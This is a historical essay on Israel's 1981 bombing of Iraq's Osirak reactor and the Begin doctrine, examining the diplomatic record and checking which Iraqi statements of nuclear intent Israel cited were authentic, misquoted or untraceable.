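# Osirak 1981 and the Begin doctrine as a precedent for striking on declared intent

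## The reactor, the raid and the Begin doctrine

Osirak was a nuclear research reactor that France built for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft bombed it on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating. The next day, the government of Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq had intended to make atomic bombs there and that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had openly named Israel as the target. It also said that Israel would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. That promise is now called the Begin doctrine.

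Governments, lawyers and historians have argued about the raid ever since, often conflating four separate questions: whether Israel quoted the threat correctly, whether Iraq wanted a bomb, whether it was close to having one, and whether the strike helped. The raid can also be compared to recent proposals for states to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

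A nuclear bomb needs a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent U-235, an isotope that splits readily and makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium; bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when the common uranium isotope, U-238, absorbs neutrons, and chemists must then separate it from the irradiated uranium, a step called reprocessing. A research reactor such as Osirak generates no electricity but supplies neutrons for experiments, testing materials and making medical isotopes. Osirak still raised suspicion because it offered Iraq a possible route to either bomb material. Its fuel was about 93 per cent U-235, so Iraq could have used it in a bomb if it diverted enough. Its operators could also have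 bred plutonium by placing ordinary uranium in or around the core. How much Iraq could have gained either way depended on the quantities involved and on who was monitoring the reactor.

### From the purchase to the bombing

According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, a sympathetic account that relies heavily on the recollections of Israeli participants, Iraq first tried to buy a plutonium-production reactor and the means of reprocessing from France, which refused. In 1976 France instead sold Iraq a less plainly suspicious package: an Osiris-type research reactor, a smaller companion reactor, a limited supply of enriched uranium and technical training. The sale agreement restricted the reactor to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was to apply safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material to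 weapons. These details come from an essay by the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, which Shafaq News republished as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). The French formed the name Osirak from Osiris and Iraq. The Iraqis called the reactor Tammuz 1, after the month in which the Ba'ath party had come to power.

Attacks on the project began in 1979, the year construction started. On 5 April, three days before the French were due to ship the reactor's core, unidentified men broke into the plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, fixed explosive charges to the core and fled. Time magazine's *Attack* put the resulting delay at two years. On 14 June 1980, in a Paris hotel, someone bludgeoned to death Yahya El Mashad, the Egyptian-born scientist whom Time described as the head of Iraq's nuclear programme. The police arrested nobody. Time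 reported only that the French suspected Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in both cases, while the Archive's essay in Shafaq News attributes both to Israel. France delivered the first enriched uranium to Iraq the month after the killing.

In September 1980 Iraq went to war with Iran, and on the 30th two Iranian F-4 Phantoms bombed Tuwaitha, causing slight damage. Two days after the Israeli raid, Samuel Lewis (1981), the American ambassador to Israel, sent Washington a cable titled *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*. He wrote that the Iranians' only "success" was to scare away the French and Italian technicians for several months. He had come to believe that Israel had planned its own strike for about the same time as the Iranian attack and called it off when the Iranians struck first.

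Begin's ministers disagreed about how to respond to an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Time listed Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer among the opponents of a raid, all worried about relations with the United States, and Ariel Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir among the supporters. Outside the cabinet, the doubters included the heads of Mossad and of Military Intelligence and two former defence ministers, Ezer Weizman and Shimon Peres, according to The Jerusalem Post. Between them, the opponents and doubters feared that an attack would unite the Arab world, wreck the peace with Egypt, provoke an embargo, or bring retaliation against Israel's own reactor at Dimona. None of these fears depended on whether Saddam wanted a bomb. According to the Jewish Virtual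 Library, Yadin changed his mind when he learned that France was about to ship 90 kilograms of enriched uranium fuel rods. In October 1980 the cabinet approved the raid by ten votes to six.

Israel then set five dates for the attack. It dropped the first, in November 1980, because of the fighting between Iran and Iraq. Another was 10 May 1981. According to papers described in The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021), a later order set the attack for 31 May, and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, then postponed it by a week because Begin was to meet Egypt's President Sadat on 4 June.

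Eight F-16s, escorted by six F-15s, took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai on Sunday 7 June and flew low across Jordan and Saudi Arabia. King Hussein of Jordan, on holiday at Aqaba, saw them pass overhead and tried to warn Iraq, but the message never got through. The bombing took less than two minutes, and every aircraft returned. Israel reported the reactor destroyed, while the Archive's essay calls it partially destroyed. It never operated. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. Israel had chosen a Sunday because it believed the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away, and its announcement the next day wrongly claimed that none of them had been hurt.

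### What Begin told Washington

The raid surprised the Reagan administration. It should not have, and Lewis wrote his cable of 9 June largely to explain why. On 17 July 1980 Begin, convalescing at home, had summoned him and spent the whole meeting on the Iraqi reactor. He asked President Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was "too late". Lewis told Washington at the time that unless French policy changed, Israel would feel compelled to act alone, perhaps within six months, and that nobody should rule out an air strike. When he brought Begin a reassuring reply on 22 August, Begin answered that Israel "does not intend to rely on promises". On 29 September, the day before Iran bombed the reactor, the embassy reported hints that Israel might use the Iran–Iraq war as cover for an attack.

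On 17 December Lewis briefed Begin again. He said the United States had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, although the pace and scope of the programme exceeded Iraq's apparent needs and seemed meant to give it the option. American diplomats had been more definite in July 1979, when they told Italy of their "strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Lewis also told Begin that American and Israeli experts basically agreed about how far Iraq had got, with small differences over when it could explode a device. The two governments differed mainly over how much risk Israel should tolerate, and for how long.

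Then the conversation stopped. Carter had lost the November election, and the White House had grown reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons that Lewis "could not divine". Lewis was told to report the December meeting only by letter to one State Department official, which would have made the report harder for the next administration to find. He had asked for authority to update Begin every two or three months and had urged that the new team be briefed carefully. He heard nothing more, and Begin did not ask. In June Lewis wrote that the lapse might have contributed to the decision to strike. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* goes further, suggesting that Begin probably took Washington's silence for consent, but this is an inference that the cable neither confirms nor rules out.

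### The case Israel published

Israel's formal justification fills little more than a page of the Government of Israel's *Letter Dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), which its ambassador to the United Nations sent to the Security Council the day after the raid. Ten days later, Walter Stoessel, the acting US Secretary of State, restated the argument point by point in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). The argument consists of four claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

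The first is hostile purpose. The Israeli government wrote that bombs from Osirak would target Israel, and that this "was clearly announced by the ruler of Iraq". It was referring to a remark that Saddam had supposedly made after the Iranian raid. The Israeli Foreign Ministry soon told its missions to stop quoting the remark, according to *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics*, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA). But the claim had other support. On 11 June the Israel Foreign Ministry (1981) pointed out that Iraq had declared itself in a state of war with Israel since 1948, had joined in the Arab–Israeli wars and had refused to sign even a ceasefire. Stoessel, defending an American condemnation of the raid, agreed that Iraq had made no secret of its enmity. Iraq's enmity towards Israel was therefore agreed, but it was disputed whether Iraq intended this particular reactor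 for bombs. As evidence that it did, the Israeli government relied mainly on intelligence "sources whose reliability is beyond any doubt", which it did not name. In December Begin still declined to identify the source, according to JTA's *Text of Begin's Statement* (1981).

The letter's second claim is that the reactor could produce Hiroshima-size bombs "whether from enriched uranium or from plutonium". At his press conference on 9 June, Begin spoke of three to five 20-kiloton bombs "in the near future", Time reported. Other Israeli estimates were slower. According to the Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981*, the intelligence finding was that there would be bombs within five years of the reactor's start. Iraq replied that, unlike Israel, it had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that its reactor and fuel were under IAEA controls, and that inspectors had accounted for all the enriched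 uranium.

Israel set the date of the raid based on a claim about radiation. A reactor that has not run contains fresh fuel, which is only weakly radioactive. Once it runs, the splitting of uranium fills the core with intensely radioactive waste, which a bomb can scatter by breaking the core open. The Government of Israel said it had learned of two possible start dates, the beginning of July and the beginning of September 1981. It argued that an attack after the reactor started would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could contemplate one. The letter refers to tens of thousands of residents being hurt; a day later, Begin spoke of hundreds of thousands. The deadline was unusual because it depended on when Israel could no longer attack without causing more civilian harm than it was willing to inflict, rather than on when Iraq would have a bomb, which might be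 years later.

Lewis wrote that the narrow window had "credibility", provided one accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one, two or three years was an unacceptable risk. American experts agreed that the reactor was essentially ready to start once technicians had received and installed the remaining fuel elements.

Israel also claimed that diplomacy had failed. The letter accuses two European governments, meaning France and Italy, of helping Iraq in return for oil, and "again" calls on them to stop. Stoessel reported Israel's claim that it had exhausted every diplomatic remedy, and said the United States disagreed. Both views have some merit. Israel had pressed Paris, Rome and Washington for years without stopping the project. But France had just changed presidents. Peres told Begin that François Mitterrand, who won the election of 10 May, had agreed to restrict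 French nuclear activities and that the new government deserved a chance to change the policy on Iraq. France had also told the Americans in confidence about technical measures that would make the reactor and its fuel harder to misuse. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis, according to the Archive's essay in Shafaq News.

Israelis argued most about the raid's timing. The country was to vote on 30 June, three weeks after the raid, and the opposition Labour Party accused Begin of bombing for political gain. Its spokesman, Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff, said he had information that the reactor was less advanced than Begin claimed. He told JTA and other reporters that the air force could have waited until after the vote, because Begin would stay in office for several months even if he lost. By the government's own dates, Gur was right only if the reactor was due to start in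 September rather than early July. Begin responded by releasing a private letter of 10 May in which Peres had urged him not to strike. Peres insisted that he had objected only to striking on the day of the French election.

Lewis thought electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and that another likely motive was to frighten Syria into removing missiles from Lebanon. The election cannot easily explain the raid itself, since the cabinet had approved it in October and first scheduled it for November. It could have hastened the final order even if Begin was not seeking votes, because he reportedly feared that a Labour government would shelve the plan. The election may better explain why Israel publicized the raid. Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later headed Military Intelligence, wrote in *The Begin Doctrine*, for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel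 Aviv, that Israel had decided not to claim responsibility and that Begin claimed it anyway, "apparently due to the upcoming elections". If Yadlin is right, the doctrine became public partly because of the election, which Begin's party, Likud, won.

### The doctrine and its trigger

The doctrine's founding text is a sentence near the end of the letter of 8 June, in which the Government of Israel declared that "under no circumstances" would it "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people". Begin made clear that he meant this as a standing rule. He told reporters that Israel would destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, and a few days later he said on the American network CBS that "this attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post). Yadlin counts Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 as the second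 application. Daily Alert's *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, a digest of an article by the political scientist Gerald Steinberg, describes the Israeli attack on Iran in June 2025 as another.

Begin's sentence specifies an enemy, a weapon under development and a target, but it does not require the enemy to have announced anything. His answers to reporters did not require an announcement either. As JTA summarised them, Israel would strike nuclear installations in any Arab country if it decided that they could produce weapons to attack Israel. On that reading, enmity and capability are enough, and Israel judges both. Eitan's private view was cruder still and depended on who would hold the bomb. In a letter to South Africa's defence minister, which the Wilson Center has put online, he wrote of Israel's "iron determination" not to let "these crazy Arabs" have nuclear weapons.

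Later versions of the doctrine add declared intent, meaning what a state's leaders or organs say they aim to do. Yadlin wrote in 2018 that it covers countries that are hostile to Israel "and that call for its destruction". The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* refers to "an avowed enemy". This rule is narrower and easier to defend abroad, since outsiders can check a public threat but not an unnamed intelligence source. But a call for Israel's destruction is evidence of enmity, not a statement that a given reactor will make bombs. The announcement of 8 June treated Saddam as having come close to saying the latter. In 1981, then, Israel used declared intent as part of its public proof, but Begin did not make it a condition for acting.

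Sources use different words for this kind of attack. Lewis used both "pre-emptive" and "preventive" in the same cable, and the entry on Iraq in Country Studies calls the raid a "preemptive strike". Strategists usually distinguish the two. A pre-emptive strike forestalls an attack that the striker believes is imminent, as when an enemy army is massing at the border. A preventive strike removes a threat that may arise later, while it is still easy to remove. Osirak was preventive by this test, even on Israel's own account, because the reactor had not started, Iraq had no bomb, and the danger Begin described to Lewis was one to three years away. The raid was urgent only in that Israel would soon lose the chance to bomb the reactor before it started. Yadlin regards this as a dilemma built into any attack on a reactor, because an early strike is feasible but few other governments will think it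 legitimate, and by the time they might, the reactor is radioactive.

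## What Iraq said in public, and the quotation Israel could not trace

The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) said that Saddam had announced the reactor's purpose after Iranian aircraft slightly damaged it in 1980. According to the statement, he stressed that the Iranians had attacked it in vain, because Iraq was building it "against Israel alone". If he did say this, Israel had better evidence than a general threat, because a head of state had explained what this particular reactor was for.

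The attribution varied from the first day. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency, reporting the communiqué on 8 June, named the speaker as Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, who had handed the presidency to Saddam in July 1979, more than a year before the Iranian raid. The name may only have been a reporter's guess at who "the ruler of Iraq" was. When Begin met the press on 9 June, he named no speaker and attributed the words to the 4 October 1980 issue of *al-Thawra*, the daily of the ruling Ba'ath party, spelling out the paper's name twice. According to the transcript the U.S. Senate later printed, he quoted it as telling Iranians not to fear the reactor, which was "not intended to be used against Iran, but against the Zionist enemy". He said he had many such quotations and would give only this one.

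Begin then argued from the wording. If the reactor was for electricity, he asked, how could anyone use electricity "against" somebody? He concluded that the word could only mean an atomic bomb. The inference is fair if the quotation is exact, but it depends entirely on the phrase "used against". A looser remark, for example that Israel had reason to worry about the reactor, would not support it.

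Two days later, the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs made a broader claim in a statement protesting against Washington's suspension of aircraft deliveries. Without quoting anyone in support, it said Iraqi leaders had "neither restricted nor disguised their plans to use any weapons" against Israel, conventional or otherwise.

### Tracing the line

The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American government's monitor of foreign media, checked *al-Thawra* of 4 October 1980 and that day's supplement and did not find the sentence Begin had quoted. The serial number on its note, which the U.S. Senate printed, suggests a date of 12 June 1981, three days after the press conference.

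*Al-Thawra* did carry an editorial about the reactor that day, but its meaning was nearly the opposite of what Begin read out. The paper accused Iran's new rulers of colluding with Israel to destroy a reactor that Iraq had built "for peaceful purposes". Iran had bombed Tuwaitha four days earlier, and Ayatollah Khomeini's government presented itself as Israel's enemy, so the editorial was meant to make Khomeini look like a hypocrite.

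The monitors found something closer to Begin's line in another Baghdad paper of the same date, *al-Jumhuriyah*, which Iraq's Information Ministry published. Its editorial made the same attack on Khomeini. It reported that an Israeli military source had expressed surprise that the Iranians had not hit the reactor sooner, then asked who would gain from its destruction. The editorial said Iran would not, because the reactor could not threaten people whom Iraq regarded "as brothers". It said Israel feared the reactor and had threatened to destroy it by any available means, especially since it "constitutes a grave danger for 'Israel'". The next sentence reads, "That is what Begin and Zionist enemy circles have said."

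The most natural reading, then, is that the editorial attributed the talk of danger to Begin himself. If the editorial was the source of his quotation, he was reading out a garbled Iraqi account of his own opinion as an Iraqi admission. A suspicious reader could still take the clause about danger as the writer's own boast, since neither of the two translations in the U.S. Senate record makes clear where Begin's opinion starts. But even such a boast would mean only that the reactor endangered Israel, not that Iraq intended to use it against Israel, which was the claim Begin needed.

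Daniel Bloch, the political correspondent of the Israeli daily *Davar*, reported on 14 June that the Foreign Ministry had ordered its representatives abroad to stop using the quotation, because an American investigation had found no proof that it was accurate and Israeli officials could find no basis for it either. The U.S. Senate record includes a translation of his article. According to Bloch, the only source anyone had found was a report by the Arab affairs correspondent of an Israeli newspaper, which he did not name, and nobody could find a basis for that report. The *al-Jumhuriyah* editorial was found only after a long search, and it contained no words from Saddam. Bloch described considerable embarrassment, partly because Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Yehuda Blum, had based part of a planned speech on the quotation.

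The origin of the sentence is uncertain. Two researchers at the US Congressional Research Service thought that someone had assembled it from parts of the *al-Jumhuriyah* sentences and added other words. It could be a fabrication, or it could equally be a journalist's hurried paraphrase of an Arabic editorial, which later users put in quotation marks and credited to the more important paper. There is no evidence that Begin knew the quotation was wrong, but his government had eight months to check a newspaper that the American monitors seem to have checked in days.

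The mistake does not explain why Israel attacked. Begin had told Ambassador Lewis in July 1980 that the reactor was intolerable, more than two months before either editorial appeared. Some ministers may have seen the newspaper report by the time the cabinet approved the raid in October, but Begin had already made up his mind. The quotation mattered to the public defence of the raid, where it was the only piece of proof Begin chose to read out.

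### Eight quotations

A longer list of Iraqi statements was also circulating in Washington, and a congressional office asked the Congressional Research Service whether the quotations were real. Patricia Schwarzwalder, a researcher, and Clyde Mark, a Middle East specialist, consulted the Israeli embassy, the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau, and pro-Israeli and Arab-American organisations, among others. They reported on 15 June, and the U.S. Senate printed their findings, with translations of most of the originals, in the record of the hearing where Stoessel testified. The table lists the eight statements from oldest to newest.

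| Date and place of publication | Speaker | Statement as listed | What the researchers found | Link to the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1975, *Al-Usbu al-Arabi* (Lebanon) | Saddam, then vice-chairman of the ruling council | Acquiring nuclear technology was the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming | Not in the magazine | Direct |
| November 1976, *al-Qabas* (Kuwait) | Iraq's oil minister | All Arab states should share in making an atomic bomb; Iraq's own aims are peaceful | No copy of the newspaper available | None |
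| 1977, in the *International Herald Tribune* of June 1980 | Naim Haddad, senior member of the ruling council | "The Arabs must get an atom bomb" | In the newspaper; the list leaves out that he was responding to reports of an Israeli bomb | None |
| September 1979, speech in Brazil | Iraq's ambassador | If Israel has a bomb or nearly has one, what prevents Iraq from doing the same? | No text of the speech found | Indirect: he was marking a nuclear cooperation agreement |
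| February 1980, *al-Watan al-Arabi* (Paris) | Saddam | Military use of the atom requires a high scientific level in every field | In the magazine; the list leaves out his denial | Indirect: he was discussing Iraq's programme |
| July 1980, *The Times* (London) | Saddam, partly in a reporter's paraphrase | Arab nations will be able to use atomic weapons | In the newspaper, with words missing; the list leaves out his denial | Indirect: he was answering reports about the reactor |
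| August 1980, Iraqi News Agency | Saddam, in the agency's summary | The best response would be to destroy Tel Aviv with bombs | Correct | None |
| October 1980, *al-Thawra* (Baghdad) | Unnamed | The reactor is for use against the "Zionist enemy" | Not in the newspaper | Direct |

Of the eight quotations, Schwarzwalder and Mark judged only the August 1980 speech to be both correctly quoted and fairly presented, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. They thought the compiler had taken three others out of context in ways that might distort their meaning. The two quotations missing from the publications cited are the only two that tie Iraq's reactor directly to weapons. Without them, the list contains threats against Israel, a call for an Arab bomb and hints about the future, but no Iraqi statement that Osirak was meant to make bombs.

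Their method could not show that a newspaper had reported a quotation correctly, or that a quotation was false when the newspaper was missing. The researchers also made at least one slip. They wrote that Saddam's interviewer in February 1980 had asked whether Iran meant to build a bomb, but the translation they attached shows that he asked about Iraq.

The 1975 item would be the most valuable on the list if it were genuine, because it would show Saddam declaring a military purpose before France sold Iraq the reactor in 1976. He arrived in Paris on an official visit on 5 September 1975. But the article the researchers found in the issue of 8 September deals mainly with Iraq's relations with France. It mentions Israel only because Egypt and Israel had just signed an agreement to disengage their forces, which Iraq opposed, partly because it committed the two sides to settling the conflict peacefully.

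The supposed quotation also reads strangely as a statement by Saddam. It contrasts "nuclear arming" with the "officially declared purpose" of building a reactor. A commentator might draw that contrast, but a leader with a secret to keep would be unlikely to offer it to an interviewer. He may have said something like it elsewhere, but using the quotation would require finding the original.

### Denials and threats in 1980

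Most of the authentic statements come from 1980, when the reactor was nearing completion and Saddam had been president for about a year. In the February interview, *al-Watan al-Arabi* asked him whether Iraq was aiming to produce an atomic bomb. Saddam replied that the theory of military uses was known everywhere, but that a state needed a certain scientific and technical level in all its branches to put it into practice. He said Iraq had "a great gap" to bridge. He also said that its planning did not rest on possessing the atom for non-peaceful purposes, and that bringing atomic weapons into the region would be "extremely harmful and dangerous". The full translation in the U.S. Senate record shows that whoever compiled the list kept the sentence about scientific level and dropped the rest.

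In the same interview Saddam said he wanted the Middle East to be a zone free of nuclear weapons. He described a campaign at the United Nations to strip Israel of its nuclear capability, so the statement supports his denial less than it seems to. Later that year Israel put forward its own draft for such a zone, to be reached by direct negotiation among all the states of the region. Iraq was foremost among the Arab states that rejected it outright, according to Blum's account in the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981). A negotiated zone would have required Iraq to deal with a state whose existence it did not accept.

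Saddam denied the charge again at a press conference in Baghdad on 21 July 1980. Robert Fisk of *The Times* quoted him as saying, "We have no programme concerning the manufacture of the atomic bomb." Saddam asked sarcastically how Arabs could produce an atomic bomb when Zionists used to say they could only ride camels and weep over their ruined houses. He also pointed out that Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that nobody asked what Israel was making at Dimona.

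But Fisk also reported that Saddam had "implied several times that Arab nations would be able to use atomic weapons", and that he had warned anyone who wanted to be Iraq's enemy to expect an enemy "totally different in the very near future". Schwarzwalder and Mark were right that the list was misleading because it left out the denial, but the article is not reassuring even with the denial included. Saddam was disclaiming a weapon while hinting at its advantages, and the Israeli government could reasonably have found that more worrying than if he had said nothing. However, the hint about atomic weapons is Fisk's interpretation, and the words he attributed to Saddam about the future concern nuclear energy, industry and millions of Arabs using advanced technology.

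In an editorial the same day, *The Times* thought the likeliest response to the denial was "He would, wouldn't he?" It added that Saddam might still be telling the truth, since an oil state with a growing population had sensible reasons to want nuclear power. It also thought that Iraq's actions towards Israel and its other neighbours had been less warlike than its words, a judgment that looked weaker two months later, when Iraq went to war with Iran. The editorial's immediate worry, which did not depend on any quotation, was that by about 1985 Iraq would be able to arm itself with nuclear weapons, whatever it now intended.

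The most violent authentic statement came on 19 August, when Saddam spoke at a housing project in Baghdad. Arab governments were discussing a boycott of states that moved their embassies to Jerusalem. According to the Iraqi News Agency's summary, he said that a better decision than a boycott would be "to destroy Tel Aviv with bombs", and that Arabs should use all available weapons until they could answer the enemy with bombs. He ended by promising that Iraq would vent its anger on Israel when the time came. The news agency belonged to Iraq's government, so Baghdad almost certainly wanted the world to read this. Senator Alan Cranston had referred to the speech earlier on the day of the hearing, and the U.S. Senate record shows that the committee's chairman, Charles Percy, told him it "did not specify nuclear weapons".

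One phrase may suggest that Saddam was nonetheless alluding to nuclear weapons. Iraq already had an air force and ordinary bombs, so a reader may wonder which bombs were not yet available. An innocent explanation is that Iraq has no border with Israel and could not fight it without help from other Arab states. Saddam complained in the same speech that Iraq would have gone further if the decision had been its own, but that it had to work with its "Arab brothers". He also called Iraq's nuclear work peaceful and described the Iraqi bomb as an Israeli allegation.

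The next sentence in the agency's summary, which Schwarzwalder and Mark did not discuss, states that Iraq's "great experience must be for the liberation of Palestine and for nothing else". Because it follows the remarks about nuclear technology so closely, someone building a case against Iraq could have used it to greater effect than the line from *al-Thawra*. It probably refers to Iraq's whole programme of national development, which Saddam had praised a few sentences earlier as "the path of science". But the sentence is genuine, and it comes closer than anything else on the list to linking Iraq's scientific ambitions with the fight against Israel.

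Only one authentic statement is an outright call for a nuclear weapon, and it came not from Saddam but from Naim Haddad, a member of the Revolutionary Command Council, Iraq's highest governing body. At an Arab League meeting in 1977, after noting reports that Israel might already have nuclear weapons, Haddad said that the Arabs must get an atom bomb and should have whatever they needed to defend themselves. Jonathan Kandell repeated the remark three years later in the *International Herald Tribune*. He wrote that Iraqi leaders had asserted an interest in nuclear weapons "only occasionally", and quoted a Western diplomat who thought they had done as little as possible to advertise their nuclear potential. Haddad's seniority makes his remark hard to dismiss, and he made it after Iraq had bought Osirak. But he called for a bomb for "the Arabs", as a counterweight to Israel's, and did not mention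 Iraq's reactor.

### What Blum told the Security Council

Blum did not use the quotation in his long speech to the Security Council on 12 June, two days before *Davar* reported that the Foreign Ministry had withdrawn it. Either someone had warned him or he had his own doubts, and the date on the monitors' note makes a warning plausible. According to the Security Council record, he did include three other statements from the list that Schwarzwalder and Mark were then checking.

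Blum told the Council that a Lebanese weekly had quoted Saddam in 1975 calling Iraq's acquisition of nuclear technology the first Arab attempt at nuclear armament. The researchers could not find this quotation in the magazine. He then cited the report in *al-Qabas* that the oil minister wanted all Arab states to take part in producing an atomic bomb. Nobody could check that quotation. In the version on the list, the minister had first said that Iraq intended to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but Blum omitted that sentence. Last, he quoted Haddad but left out his reference to Israeli weapons. Blum relied on press reports for all three quotations, which protected him from the charge of inventing them.

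His evidence was stronger on Iraq's hostility to Israel than on bombs, because Iraqi officials had repeatedly rejected peace in public. In October 1973, after the Council called for a ceasefire in the war that Egypt and Syria had begun that month, Baghdad announced that it did not consider itself a party to any armistice, ceasefire or peace negotiations with Israel, "now or in the near future". In June 1977 President al-Bakr called for "the liquidation of the racist Zionist entity". In October 1978 the Iraqi ambassador in New Delhi told a press conference that "the only solution is war".

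Blum's best evidence was the National Charter, which Saddam proclaimed in February 1980, the same month that *al-Watan al-Arabi* published his denial. The charter committed Arab states to settling disputes peacefully, but made an exception for Israel, which it called a "deformed entity" and not a state. It also committed Iraq to all-out warfare against Israel and called on other Arab states to join in, using "all means and techniques". The text was easy to find because Iraq itself had asked the United Nations to circulate it, and Blum had protested about it to the Secretary-General in March 1980. Of everything Iraq said in public, the charter gives the most support to the Foreign Ministry's claim of 11 June about "any weapons". But "all means and techniques" is a general phrase, and the passages Blum cited do not mention nuclear weapons.

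In private, Saddam spoke of Israel to his advisers with the same hostility as the charter, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb* (2011). Part of what is known about those meetings comes from recordings that American forces captured after 2003.

Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, had spoken just before Blum. He said that Iraq wanted nuclear energy for economic development and that 34 other countries had imported research reactors before Iraq did. He also reminded the UN Security Council of a letter dated 29 July 1980, in which Iraq had accurately warned it that Israel's publicity campaign was a prelude to an air strike on the reactor.

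Hammadi's own evidence was uneven. The foreign minister told the United Nations that Iraq believed Israeli aircraft had already raided the site twice, on 27 September 1980, a charge that Blum rejected. But in October 1980, *al-Jumhuriyah* had named Khomeini and two of his colleagues as the people who tried to destroy the reactor. Iraq was at war with Iran, and its press had treated an Iranian attack as a service to Israel. Iraqi officials chose their public claims, denials as well as threats, to suit the audience.

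When Blum spoke again on 19 June, he used no Iraqi quotations about nuclear weapons. According to the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), he put seven technical questions to Hammadi, including why Iraq had insisted on weapons-grade fuel and why a country with so much oil needed the reactor. He spoke of intent only in general terms, saying that Iraq "makes no secret of its ambitions to obliterate another country" and that its "declarations and deeds" gave Israel a legal right to act. Blum did not explain the change, but the *Davar* article and the Congressional Research Service's report had both appeared since his first speech, and either would have been a good reason to stop quoting newspapers. In another embarrassment that month, Israel had to correct its account of a supposed secret laboratory beneath the reactor.

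### Statements made after the raid, and quotations that survived

On 10 June, after the reactor had been destroyed, the Iraqi information minister, Latif Jassem, wrote in *al-Jumhuriyah* that the raid showed Israel knew its "real and decisive danger" came from Iraq. Blum told the UN Security Council that this removed any lingering doubt about Iraq's nuclear intentions. It did not, because Jassem was boasting about Iraq's importance and, in the words Blum quoted, did not say that the reactor had been the danger. Blum treated the boast as an admission, as someone had apparently done with the same newspaper's editorial the previous October.

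Saddam himself was more explicit a fortnight later. In an address on Baghdad radio he asked "all peace-loving nations in the world" to help the Arabs acquire atomic arms to balance Israel's, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Iraq's Open Call for Nuclear Weapons Confirms Israel's Fears* (1981). The fears in the headline are those of William Berkowitz, president of the Jewish National Fund, who argued that the speech further justified the raid. The speech is a much stronger declaration of intent than anything authentic on the congressional list, since the head of state was asking for nuclear weapons. But it is worthless as evidence of what Israel knew on 7 June, because Saddam gave it after Israel had bombed his reactor. He may have been revealing an old aim, or he may have formed or hardened it because of the attack, and the speech alone is not enough to tell which.

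The *al-Thawra* quotation continued to circulate after its withdrawal. Time used it in its long account of the raid, which said Begin had built his case "on Iraqi documents" and expressed no doubt about them. The Israeli government statement, including the remark it attributes to Saddam, is still on the Jewish Virtual Library's website, with no note that Israeli diplomats had to stop using the quotation. Popular histories also paraphrase the idea, saying that Baghdad assured its neighbours that any Iraqi bomb would be for use only against Israel.

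Newer retellings use other quotations as evidence of Iraq's intent. *How Iraq's nuclear program forged Israel's "Begin Doctrine"*, a popular account from Unpacked, says that Saddam was open about his intentions and quotes him as calling the "search for technology with military potential" a response to Israel's nuclear armament. The passage gives no date, occasion or publication for the remark. It may be genuine, and it is more plausible than Begin's line because it resembles what Haddad said in 1977. Without a source, though, readers cannot check it, just as Begin's audience could not check his quotation on 9 June.

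## What Saddam said in private, and how much threats reveal

When American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003, they captured much better evidence of what Saddam wanted. They took thousands of hours of his meetings and telephone calls, which his staff had taped, and millions of other state records. Begin could not have cited any of this in 1981, but it helps show whether Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon and what he wanted it for, which the newspaper quotations could not settle.

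### The captured records

For *The Saddam Tapes*, Woods, Palkki and Stout reviewed summaries of more than 2,300 hours of conversation, looking for discussions of national security, and printed extracts from 87 recordings. In 2010 the National Defense University in Washington opened an archive for scholars, the Conflict Records Research Center. The centre's *Saddam Hussein Regime Collection* lists over 930 records and 200 hours of tape, less than a tenth of the hours reviewed for the book. Columbia Journalism School (2019) called the centre "former" when it asked the Pentagon for the Saddam files under the Freedom of Information Act. The Wilson Center has put some of the translations online.

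The tapes cover Osirak's early years thinly. On 7 January 1981 Saddam told his staff to record all telephone conversations, and the number of tapes, especially on military subjects, rises afterwards. By then France had sold Iraq the reactor and largely built it. Many recordings start or stop in the middle of a conversation. Iraqi officials also destroyed records on sensitive subjects, including weapons of mass destruction, and Saddam sometimes kept things off tape. When a discussion in about 1991 turned to people missing since the Gulf War, he ordered his staff to "turn off the recording". The lack of a surviving tape containing an order to make bombs at Osirak would therefore prove very little.

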